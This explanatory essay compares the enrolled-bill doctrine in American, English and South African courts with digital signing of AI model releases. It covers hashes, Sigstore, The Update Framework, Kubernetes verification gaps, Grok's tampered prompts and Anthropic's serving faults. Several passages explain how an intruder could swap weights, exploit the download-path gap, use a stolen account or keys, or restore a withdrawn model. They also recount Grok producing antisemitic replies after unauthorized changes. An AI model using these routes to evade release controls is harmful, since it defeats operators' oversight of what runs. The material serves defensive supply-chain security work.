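The panel's opinion no longer has legal force, but it contains a careful argument. Graves read *Marshall Field* and *Harwood* as decisions about evidence. In both cases a litigant wanted to use other documents to show that the signed text was the wrong one. Texas, however, accepted the text, the vote and the signatures, and asked only whether the proxy rule was constitutional. If the doctrine applied, Graves wrote, a court would have to find as a matter of law something that both sides agreed was false. He also relied on the footnote in *Munoz-Flores* and on the condition in *Noel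 Canning* that the Senate's rule be valid.

The government cited three federal appeals decisions in which courts had used the doctrine to reject claims of a missing quorum. In one, the defendant, Gonzalez-Arenas, argued that the House had lacked a quorum when it voted on the statute that gives federal courts the power to try federal crimes. Accepting that argument would have opened nearly every federal conviction to question. Graves thought those cases were different because each would have required the judges to count the members in the chamber. One defendant had relied on gaps and vague passages in the Congressional Record, the published account of what happens on the floor.

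The government also warned of the disruption that would follow if courts could strike down statutes for lack of a quorum. A brief for the Democratic congressman Jerrold Nadler, published by his House office, went further, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress alone the authority to decide its own procedure. Graves replied that courts have no more right to refuse a case within their jurisdiction than to take one outside it. That may sufficiently answer the point about authority, but it does not address disruption. People had relied on the spending Act for more than two years, and it made no difference to them whether the facts about its passage were agreed or disputed.

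Another difficulty with making everything depend on whether the parties agree about the facts is that *Harwood* and *Public Citizen* should then have gone the other way. In *Harwood*, the parties agreed to treat the officers' statements about the missing clause as true, but the Supreme Court still would not use them. The facts in *Public Citizen* were also largely undisputed.

A better explanation is that the litigants in those cases had proof that the text the officers had certified was not the one both houses passed. The Texas case involved no such evidence. The House had published the number of proxies, and its presiding officer had announced that they counted. Graves made part of this point when he wrote that the claim did not meaningfully contradict the bill's enrolment, and that "we take Congress at its word". A signature also implies that the House passed the bill, which Texas denied,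 but Texas based its denial on a legal argument about facts published in the Record.

Although these facts were undisputed, counts of the members present differ. Wilson's figures put 201 members in the chamber, while Graves gave the number as 205, apparently by including the four members who did not vote. The discrepancy made no difference because a quorum under House rules was 218. If the number had been close to 218, a court would have had to decide who was in the room, which the Supreme Court refused to do in *Noel Canning*.

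The approach also gives legislatures an awkward incentive to record less, because doing so would help protect their laws from this kind of lawsuit. The House exposed its Act to challenge by keeping an accurate record of the proxies. The Senate often passes measures by unanimous consent, when few senators are present and a single objection would stop the measure. Because it takes no count, its record contains nothing that a challenger could use.

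### What a quorum requires

Texas's constitutional argument relied heavily on the rest of the Quorum Clause, which lets a smaller number of members "compel the Attendance of absent Members". Texas said this power makes sense only if attendance is physical. Graves thought this assumed what Texas had to prove, since a house that met online could order its absent members to log on. He found history more helpful, because the Senate has used unanimous consent since 1789 and, according to a brief from the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, has confirmed 69 Supreme Court justices that way. *Quorum counting*, a post on 600 Camp, a blog about the Fifth Circuit, explains that the panel also feared a physical requirement would let a minority block legislation by staying away.

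The full court drew the opposite conclusion from the text and the history. Wilson wrote that members of Congress must be present to make a quorum and that "'Proxy presence' does not count." He cited the clause's original understanding, the practice of Congress since the Founding, and a Supreme Court decision more than 125 years old. Each house has wide discretion over its procedure, but it must still comply with the clause.

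Eight judges dissented. Judge Haynes wrote briefly that it was not appropriate to "throw out" the House of Representatives in this area. Graves wrote for himself and six others. *Court Rules House Proxy Voting Unconstitutional in 9 to 8 Vote* (Henderson, 2026) reports that he returned to the two centuries of unanimous consent. He also attacked the remedy, asking why the ruling should affect only "one small sliver" of the law if the House had passed all of it unconstitutionally. *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes that passage and Graves's description of the decision as "illogical, inexplicable, and invalid".

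The ruling was narrow partly because courts normally decide only the claims that a party with standing brings, and Texas had standing to challenge only the pregnancy provisions. But the court's reasoning applies to the whole Act. As Henderson noted, the decision could encourage challenges to other laws that the House passed while proxy voting was in force. The government can still ask the Supreme Court to review the case. Until a court rules otherwise, the spending Act remains in force, except for the pregnancy provisions as they apply to the state of Texas.

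### The states try other rules

State courts need not follow *Marshall Field* when they review state statutes, and they often have more to check because many state constitutions contain procedural rules that the federal one lacks. For example, a legislature may have to read a bill on three separate days, or record a majority of all elected members in favour of a spending bill.

Some states nevertheless follow the federal rule. Others let the legislative journals contradict the signed Act, in some cases only on matters that the constitution requires the journals to record. Under this "journal entry" rule, a litigant may win by showing that the journal records too few votes. A clerk who remembers the vote differently cannot help either side, because the journal is now conclusive, as the signed Act is under the federal rule. The quality of the journals therefore becomes very important.

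Kentucky changed its rule in *D & W Auto Supply v. Department of Revenue* (1980). Businesses challenged a litter-control law, arguing that it appropriated money and had not received the votes that the state constitution required for such a bill. Kentucky's highest court had treated signed Acts as conclusive since 1896, but it now adopted a rebuttable presumption, under which courts assume a signed Act is valid unless a challenger proves otherwise by "clear, satisfactory and convincing evidence". The judges observed that modern record-keeping had removed one of the original reasons for the old rule, which was essentially Chief Justice Beasley's complaint that notes were taken hastily in a noisy chamber.

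Illinois took the opposite course in its 1970 constitution, which has the presiding officers sign each bill to certify that "the procedural requirements for passage have been met". The signature therefore covers the procedure as well as the text, and the Illinois Supreme Court accepts it as conclusive. The court has complained more than once that legislators ignore the requirement to read bills on three days, and has warned that it may reconsider its position. This suggests that a conclusive certificate can weaken the procedure it certifies, because officers can sign it without consequence when legislators have skipped a step.

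### The case against the federal rule

In *Legislative Supremacy in the United States?* (2009), the Israeli legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov argues more broadly that the enrolled-bill rule creates a form of legislative supremacy that the American system otherwise rejects. Courts strike down Acts whose content violates the Constitution, because Congress is not the final judge of its own powers. Under the rule, however, Congress has the last word on whether it followed the Constitution's rules for making law, and in practice two of its officers exercise that power. Bar-Siman-Tov also argues that judges have in effect handed part of their job to those officers, and that the practical reasons given for the rule in 1892 are much weaker now that reliable records exist.

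Reliable records resolve Chief Justice Beasley's complaint about the journals, but not the Mississippi judges' worry about the number of inquiries. They might make that worry worse by giving litigants better evidence.

The constitutional argument is harder to answer. Scalia's appeal to mutual respect does not explain why judges should respect Congress's view of its procedure more than its view of free speech. The best reply is that a defect in passage is harder to remedy. A defect in content usually affects one provision, which a court can often remove while leaving the rest of the Act alone, but a defect in passage affects everything that passed in the same vote. In the Texas case that meant most of the federal government's funding for a year, and the full court avoided the difficulty only because Texas had asked for so little. The lower federal courts cannot act on Bar-Siman-Tov's criticism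 anyway, because only the Supreme Court can overrule *Marshall Field*.

### Hunting, and an assent given twice

English courts have also been willing to answer one question about how an Act was passed. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), supporters of hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004, which banned the hunting of most wild mammals with dogs. The House of Lords had refused to pass the bill, so the Commons used the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, which allow most bills to become law without the Lords' consent after a delay. The Act's opening words recorded the authority of the Queen and the Commons alone. Its text would therefore have failed the test in *The Prince's Case*, which required the assent of the monarch, the Lords and the Commons.

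The challengers argued that the 1949 Act was invalid. It had shortened the delay, and Parliament had passed it without the Lords' consent by using the 1911 procedure. They said that nobody could use that procedure to loosen its own conditions. If they were right, neither the 1949 Act nor the Hunting Act was law.

The nine judges agreed to hear the challenge and unanimously rejected it. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, distinguished *Pickin* because the court only had to interpret the 1911 Act, which Parliament could not do for it, and did not have to investigate what had happened inside Parliament. The Act does protect some facts from challenge, since it makes the Speaker's certificate that a bill has met the conditions "conclusive for all purposes". The judges' position was therefore close to the one the Fifth Circuit adopted about two decades later, that a court can decide a legal question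 without questioning the legislature's account of the facts.

Parliament was more cautious in 2019. In September the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully prorogued Parliament (ended its session) and that the prorogation had no effect. During the prorogation ceremony, officials had also announced the Queen's assent to a bill for restoring the Palace of Westminster. The Speaker told the Commons that the assent would have to be announced again, and Parliament repeated the announcement on October 8, even though it could have relied on the courts' reluctance to question the Act.

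### Four rules

The strictest rule makes the signed text conclusive on every question about how an Act was passed. Scalia would have applied it to disputes over a bill's origin and quorum, and it would have ended the Texas case at once. A challenger can still contest the Act's meaning and, in the United States, its content. This rule gives people who rely on statutes the most certainty, but they depend entirely on the legislature to enforce its own procedure.

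The Fifth Circuit applies a slightly looser rule, under which the signed text is conclusive only on disputed facts. A court will not take evidence about which words passed or who was in the chamber, but it will decide whether a procedure that the legislature openly used, such as proxy voting, was lawful. The 13-month limit in the Deficit Reduction Act should survive under this rule, at least if courts continue to follow *Harwood*, because the challenge to it depends on contradicting the signed text.

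Kentucky's rebuttable presumption goes further and lets the challenger contradict the officers. The outcome then depends mostly on whether the challenger can meet the burden of proof. A vague journal or a clerk's uncertain memory would not defeat an Act. But a signed engrossed bill showing that the House had voted for 36 months probably would, so a Kentucky court might well have invalidated the Deficit Reduction Act.

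Under full review, the signature has no special weight, and a court examines the legislature's procedure like any other constitutional question. South Africa's Constitutional Court did this in *Doctors for Life International v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2006). The country's constitution requires Parliament to involve the public in making laws. The judges looked at how the second chamber had handled several health bills, including whether it had held the public hearings it promised, and declared two of the resulting Acts invalid. They suspended the order for 18 months so that the Acts would stay in force while Parliament passed them again properly.

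## How does a digital signature show which model was approved?

All four rules assume that a judge can find the signed text and read it. This is simple for a law on paper, because the officers sign the same document that contains its words, but it is harder for a model. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's online catalogue takes up 131 gigabytes, and nobody could tell by looking whether one number in it had changed. Engineers therefore compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file and sign a list of the hashes.

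### From files to a signed list

A hash function computes a fixed-length value, called a hash, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but a slightly different file produces one that looks unrelated. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello", which a computer stores with one bit changed, begins 185f8db3.

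The hash function must also be collision resistant, which means that it is extremely hard to find two different files with the same hash (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*). Otherwise, someone could prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same hash, get the first approved and deploy the second.

The signing software hashes every file in the release and creates a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry in the manifest gives a file's path and hash. The signer then uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a digital signature from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this manifest and that nobody has altered it since. One signature covers the whole release because changing any file changes its hash, which then no longer matches the manifest.

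The signer can also record the signature in a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove old ones. The log software hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single value remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The operator signs and publishes this value. Any change to an old entry would change the final value, so people who had kept an earlier one could show that somebody had rewritten the log. The log therefore exposes the kind of tampering that Chief Justice Beasley feared in legislative journals, provided that somebody checks the published values.

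Before loading the model, the operator's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. Suppose the release board in the earlier invented case approves checkpoint 41,000, and the release has three files: the weights, a settings file, and a tokeniser, which divides text into the pieces the model processes. After the company signs the manifest, one byte of the weights file changes on the server. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

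| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e50d2 | 02b9e417 |
| Settings | a94f83b6 | a94f83b6 |
| Tokeniser | 3d60c9f1 | 3d60c9f1 |

The signature on the manifest is valid and two of the files match, but the weights don't, so the software doesn't load the model. The comparison doesn't show whether a failing disk or an intruder caused the mismatch, or whether the change would have affected the model's behaviour.

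An intruder might try to hide the change by writing 02b9e417 into the manifest. All three files would then match the manifest, but the signature check would fail because the company computed the signature from the original manifest. If the intruder signed the new manifest with a different key, the check against the company's public key would also fail. To get the altered file accepted, the intruder would need the company's private key or control of the computer that does the checking.

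### What a match proves

A successful signature check proves that the files contain the same bytes as the files the signer listed, and that whoever signed the list could use a particular key. It shows which model was approved only if the key is the right one and the list describes the files that the board approved.

The second condition can fail without any attack. If an engineer points the signing program at the folder for checkpoint 41,500 by mistake, the program will hash and sign those files, and every later check will succeed. A signing program works like the Speaker in *Harwood*, who signed whatever bill the committee chairman handed him. A board can guard against this mistake by writing the hash of the approved files into its decision, so that anyone can compare it with the manifest.

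A match also does not prove that the signer had authority to approve a release, or that the model is safe. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. Its signature on the Llama 3.1 files shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that Meta produced the same files or that anyone at either company judged them fit for a particular use.

Courts accept the presiding officers' signatures as proof of passage partly because Congress has long used them that way. A digital signature does not by itself show that a model was approved. For it to show that, a company or a legislature would have to make a rule that certain people may use a certain key only after the release authority has approved the model.

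### A common format

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched the first full version of a free tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as suitable for models of any format or size. The underlying format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model to sign it. One manifest can cover the weights, settings, tokenisers and datasets.

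The format also has an optional section, which the working group planned to use for details about the model such as its training data sources, version, hardware and compliance. In June 2025 the format did not yet support such fields. A signature in the basic format therefore identifies a set of files and a signer, but has no standard field for a release authority's approval. Google (2025) had similar plans for signed records that both people and machines could read. It also wanted to build signing into the websites that distribute models and the software that trains them, so that developers would not have to change their code.

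NVIDIA has used the format for all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and says it was the first major model hub to do so. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, runs one command and sees the message "Verification succeeded". Under the published instructions, the certificate comes from the same NVIDIA service as the model, so someone who took over that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A careful customer would download the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it for later checks.

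NVIDIA uses the tool, but it is still at an early stage of development. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the latest version in a package listing from May 2026, still carries the label "alpha", the term developers use for early-stage software.

### Signing with an identity instead of a key

Sigstore, an open-source project, is meant to avoid the problem with NVIDIA's certificate by having users check the signer's identity instead of a long-lived key. According to its documentation, signers who rely on keys have to make a public key easy to find without letting an attacker replace it. If a key is stolen, they also have to persuade users that the replacement is genuine.

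Sigstore calls its method "keyless" signing, although the signer does briefly use a key. The signer first logs in to an existing account through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm a person's identity to another. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. When the signer uses the key, a transparency log called Rekor records the signing, so a user can establish much later that it took place while the certificate was valid. To check a model with the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user must state the identity they expect and the login provider that should have confirmed it.

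This method leaves no long-lived key to steal, but a thief who takes over a release manager's account can sign as the release manager. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Fulcio accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof that someone owns the identity. Fulcio records its certificates in a public log, where the company could find the false entry, but only if it checks the log regularly, and a customer might load the false model first. The log's operator could also falsify the time of an entry, which Sigstore considers hard over long periods but much easier over short ones.

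### The cost of hashing a very large model

Signing the manifest takes almost no time because it is short. Gan and Ghodsi measured about nine milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Nearly all of the work is in hashing the files, which the hash function must process in full.

Hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes. Gan and Ghodsi wanted a faster method because they think a model should be checked every time it is loaded. They cite a case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which an intern sabotaged the company's own models. A single check when the files first arrived would not have caught the sabotage.

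Their system, Sentry, divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them in parallel on thousands of GPU threads, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Their best method was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor, with the largest gain for the hash function SHA-3. The gains for SHA-256 were smaller, ranging from 1.1 to 30 times across all their methods on the same GPU, because ordinary processors have special instructions for that function. The best method needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer, which would let an auditor confirm that a later round of training changed only certain layers. GPT2-XL was the largest model they tested, so their results don't show how the method performs on a model a hundred times larger.

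In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) give estimates for models of more than 100 gigabytes rather than timings for particular models. They say that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to verify 100 gigabytes and that a GPU would reduce this to seconds. Elsewhere they estimate that ordinary processors would need 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes each. That works out at 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, much less than the several minutes in their other estimate.

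*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) is a better guide for very large files. It reports a test with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Downloading the files took 37 minutes on the test server. Computing the SHA-256 hash as the data arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to that time, because the processor could hash the data faster than the disk and network could deliver it. Hashing the files after the download added 53 per cent, for a total of nearly 57 minutes. Most of the extra time was spent reading the files from the disk again. For a model of 14 gigabytes, hashing after the download added only 7 per cent.

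A company that hashes a model while downloading it therefore has little reason to skip the check to save time. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify a signature, which can involve contacting Sigstore's servers, but that time does not grow with the size of the model.

### Why the check is often missing

Kliukovkin found that deciding where to check the signature is the harder problem. The study covers Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across many machines, and KServe, which runs AI models on Kubernetes. When someone asks Kubernetes to start a program, it can first apply rules that block programs without the right signature. This works for programs that arrive as container images, which are sealed packages that a request can identify by hash.

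For most models, the request contains only an address in cloud storage, and a helper program downloads the weights from there after Kubernetes has accepted the request. When the rules run, there are no files to check. A rule could look up the address and record what was there, but the storage owner or an intruder could replace the contents before the download began. Two of the four delivery methods that the study compares have this gap.

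One remedy is to package the model as a container image, so that the existing rules apply. Operators also have a commercial reason to do this. Once a machine had stored a 140-gigabyte image, it could start another copy of the model in about 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes for a fresh download from cloud storage. But the first delivery took about twice as long as a plain download, and many companies run versions of Kubernetes that do not support the newest method.

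For models that remain ordinary files, Kliukovkin proposed that the helper program check them, since it is the only part of KServe that handles every byte. The operator would specify an expected hash, an expected signer or both. In strict mode, the model would not start if the check failed or the signature was missing. Refusing unsigned files is essential because an intruder who controls the storage can delete the signature. This refusal also lets the intruder stop the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm.

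KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared in July 2026. NVIDIA was signing its models, but Kliukovkin wrote that enforcement on the download path "remains manual", so someone at the receiving company has to run the check or set it up. Red Hat distributes an add-on that inserts a check automatically, but only for workloads an operator has marked. Kliukovkin wrote the proposal and so has an interest in showing that KServe needs it, but the gap is easy to confirm because it follows from the order in which Kubernetes accepts a request and the helper downloads the files.

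Even a check at the right moment leaves a short interval before the model runs. In Kliukovkin's design, the verified files sit in storage that other programs in the same group can reach, and if the model server restarts alone, it reuses them without a new check. Spoczynski and Melara describe a similar interval when an ordinary processor verifies a model and then copies it to a GPU. Sentry shortens this interval by hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory.

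### Who may sign, and for how long

A digital signature remains valid even if the signer later withdraws its approval. If a company signs version 1 of a model, finds a serious fault and signs version 2, the signature on version 1 is still genuine. Kliukovkin points out that an intruder could therefore restore the old files and pass a check that tested only for the company's signature. The same check would also accept a different model signed with the same key. Similarly, an enrolled bill still bears the officers' genuine signatures after Congress repeals the law. Lawyers rely on an up-to-date record of which laws are in force, and a company needs an equivalent record for the models it runs.

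The Update Framework is a design for keeping such a record. Its developers began work in 2009, after two of them had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software on that operating system. The design has nothing to do with AI, but it treats the files it distributes as sealed objects and would work for weights as well as for software. It divides the signing work among four roles, each with its own keys:

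- The root role lists the keys that may sign for every role, and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role signs the list of approved files and their hashes.
- The snapshot role signs a record of the current version of each list, so that an attacker cannot combine an old list with a new one.
- The timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement that identifies the latest snapshot. If the statements stop arriving, the last one expires and the user's software reports a problem.

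For a model release, the root role would correspond to the law that requires both presiding officers to sign a bill, and the targets role to the officers themselves. Each role can require a different number of signatures. *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF* (Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a root role with six keys on separate hardware devices, any three of which are enough to sign. The organisation could still sign after losing three devices, but a thief would have to steal three. Congress in effect requires two signatures out of two, so neither officer can act alone or has a substitute key.

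Requiring several keys gives a company the protection that the Supreme Court saw in *Marshall Field*, because too many people would have to conspire. It also protects against theft. It does not help if the signers are careless. Three directors who connect their devices whenever an engineer asks are no better a safeguard than the officers in *Harwood*.

If someone steals a key, the root role signs a new root file that replaces it. When the root keys themselves change, enough holders of both the old and new keys must sign. For example, if the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A computer that has been off for a year can reach the current keys by checking each intermediate file in turn, because each is signed by keys the computer already trusts. This procedure works only if the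 thief has too few root keys to meet the required number. Otherwise, the organisation must distribute new keys by some other means, and safe recovery is "nearly impossible", according to the specification.

Withdrawing an approval is simpler, because the targets role only has to sign a new list without the model. An empty list means that no approved files are available. Each list has a version number, and the user's software rejects any list with a lower number than the one it already has, so an intruder cannot restore the withdrawn model by resending the old list. If the targets role has allowed another team to approve certain files, it can withdraw that permission by signing a new list without it.

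These rules govern which files a computer will accept, and The Update Framework lets the operator decide what to do when something goes wrong. A model already running would keep running after the company withdrew its approval, unless the operator had arranged for a new list to trigger a shutdown. An intruder who blocked the connection could also keep a computer from learning about the withdrawal until the last timestamp expired. A company that wanted withdrawals to take effect within an hour would therefore have to renew its timestamps at least once an hour.

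### Laws published with the same system

Some governments already publish their laws with The Archive Framework (TAF), which combines The Update Framework with Git, a program that records every version of a set of files. The nonprofit Open Law Library created TAF in 2019 with researchers at New York University. According to Vaderna and colleagues, 14 American jurisdictions use it, including several cities, a number of tribal governments and Washington, D.C., whose council uses it to publish its legal code. *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF* (2026), from the NYU Center for Cybersecurity, reports that at the end of 2025 Maryland became the first state to publish its regulations this way. TAF protects the published text against later alteration, but it doesn't show whether the legislature followed its procedure in passing a law.

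The Update Framework deliberately does not validate old versions of software, because they are a danger. But a court may need the exact wording of a law as it stood on the day of an accident several years ago, so TAF keeps every past version verifiable and lets publishers attach signed dates to each one. An investigator who wanted to know which model a company had approved on the day its AI caused harm would need the same kind of history, not just a list of currently approved models.

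Some publishers were used to correcting mistakes silently and had to adjust to TAF, where a correction appears as a new signed version and the mistake stays in the history. Vaderna and colleagues report that publishers came to see this as an advantage, because a text that was official for even one day was still the official text on that day. While preparing to adopt the system, several publishers also found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering dating back to the 1970s. If they had signed their files without this review, TAF would have protected those errors along with the rest of the law.

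The developers also tested TAF against different attacks. It rejected changes by someone who had broken into a publisher's account but lacked the signing keys. When an attacker with that access deleted recent history, people with an earlier copy received an error, but someone downloading the law for the first time saw nothing wrong. An attacker with enough keys for every role could publish a false version of the law that TAF accepted without an alarm.

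In that last case, the software applies something like the strictest form of the enrolled Act doctrine. The required signatures are present, and a user's computer cannot consider evidence that a thief made them. People can still discover the theft, replace the keys and sign a corrected version, just as Parliament and Congress can pass a new law to correct an old one. Until they do, every computer that checks the signatures will accept the false text as genuine.

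## Is the running service the model that was signed?

Signature checks on model files end when the model loads, but people use a running service, and the weights are only one part of it. An AI company can also give its model standing instructions that users never see, and an employee can change them at any time. A statute has no hidden parts like these. Anyone with an official copy of the Deficit Reduction Act has every word that took effect. Judges still have to interpret those words, but nobody can add a secret section after the presiding officers have signed the Act.

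### What surrounds the weights

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, software combines it with the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The model calculates a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Another program picks a token, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often this program picks a less likely token. The model may also use tools such as web search, whose results become part of its input, and separate filters may block the question or the answer. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in safeguards of this kind.

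Operators also choose the numerical precision. A company may release a model with 16 bits for each weight but run it with 4 to save memory. This is called quantisation, and it changes the answers slightly. If engineers quantise the files before delivery, the hashes change and the check fails. But if the serving software reduces the precision after loading the files, or rounds only the model's working memory, the files on disk still match the signed manifest.

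In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) studied this kind of mismatch in smaller, conventional machine-learning models, whose behaviour can depend on the software packages installed beside them. Modelstamp is a Python library that saves a manifest with each model. The manifest contains the model file's SHA-256 hash, the Python version, the platform and the installed versions of up to nine packages. Before loading the model, the library hashes the file again and compares the recorded environment with the current one. It checks only the packages relevant to that type of model, so it does not flag unrelated upgrades.

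Dhekne tested Modelstamp by saving models in one environment and checking them in another, in 14 combinations. In ten, a relevant package had changed, such as scikit-learn from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and Modelstamp correctly identified it each time. In the other four, nothing relevant had changed and Modelstamp reported nothing, even when six unrelated packages had new versions. A hash check alone would have passed in all 14.

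Eight further tests concerned tampering. Modelstamp rejected an altered model file, an edited hash, an unsigned replacement for a signed model, and a replacement signed with the wrong key. As Dhekne had predicted, it accepted the other four: a model replaced together with its unsigned manifest, edited descriptive details in an unsigned manifest, a forgery signed with the right key, and an old model restored with its old, valid signature. The forgery was possible because Modelstamp's optional signatures use one secret key that the sender and the recipient share, so anyone with that key can sign a replacement.

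All 22 results matched the predictions, but Dhekne chose the cases to test whether the library follows its own rules, so they are weak evidence of how many real faults it would catch. A new package version may not change a model's answers, and by default Modelstamp prints a warning but still loads the model. It also doesn't fully record the hardware, the GPU drivers or CUDA (NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its chips), and these omissions matter a great deal for a large language model.

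### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

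A signature on the weights would not have detected this change, because it was made to the prompt. A manifest that included a hash of the approved prompt could have, if the service could run only with that prompt and the person who made the change could not sign a new manifest. xAI instead promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub so that the public could review every change.

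The second incident came two months later, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The update added deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it stayed live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

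The weights would again have passed the check. This time a hash of the main prompt file might have passed too, because the extra instructions came from code elsewhere in the system. The manifest would have needed to cover that code or, better, the complete instructions as the model received them. Even then, the service would have matched its manifest if xAI had signed the update as routine maintenance.

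In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that one of the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's July replies did not appear in the prompt history it had published. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison suggested that it do so automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A published prompt is evidence of what the company meant to use, but it doesn't establish which prompt produced the answers users received.

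A signed manifest can record that a model has a search tool and which version, but it cannot include the pages that the tool will later find. Later that July, xAI found that when Grok 4 was asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself MechaHitler. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said, according to the company's statement in Willison (2025). xAI responded by editing the prompt.

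### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse. Anthropic found three overlapping faults and described them in an engineering report, condensed in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). None of the faults involved a change to the weights.

In the first, which began on August 5, the routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of August 31. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

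The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip, carried out some operations in 32 bits. The most likely token could differ between the two formats, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Engineers had worked around a symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude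 Performance Issues* (2025) notes that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

A manifest would have had to list the TPU servers' settings to reveal the second fault, and the token-picking code, compiler version and compiler options to reveal the third. Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's and NVIDIA's chips, so it would have needed a separate list for each type of chip. The routing fault is harder to cover, because every server could have matched its own manifest while the request went to the wrong server. Catching it would require each answer to carry a signed record of the configuration that produced it.

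Anthropic made the August 25 changes itself, and its benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the damage. If every change had required fresh approval, someone would have had to sign the new code, but a board with those test results would probably have signed it.

A similar problem arose in 2026 outside the model servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in March and April. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. The second had a bug that made the program discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. The third added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with that line, but in one of a broader set of evaluations run later, it lowered the score by 3 per cent. Customers who used Claude through Anthropic's programming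 interface (API) were unaffected, although they had the same models. The company now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

A manifest that covers only the weights misses every incident described here. Extending it to the whole product requires a new signature for each routine update, and a board that signs several times a week may soon stop reading what it signs.

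### Comparing the answers

A customer usually sees none of these files and has to judge the service by the text it returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) present a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Because even the same model gives varied answers, the auditor checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

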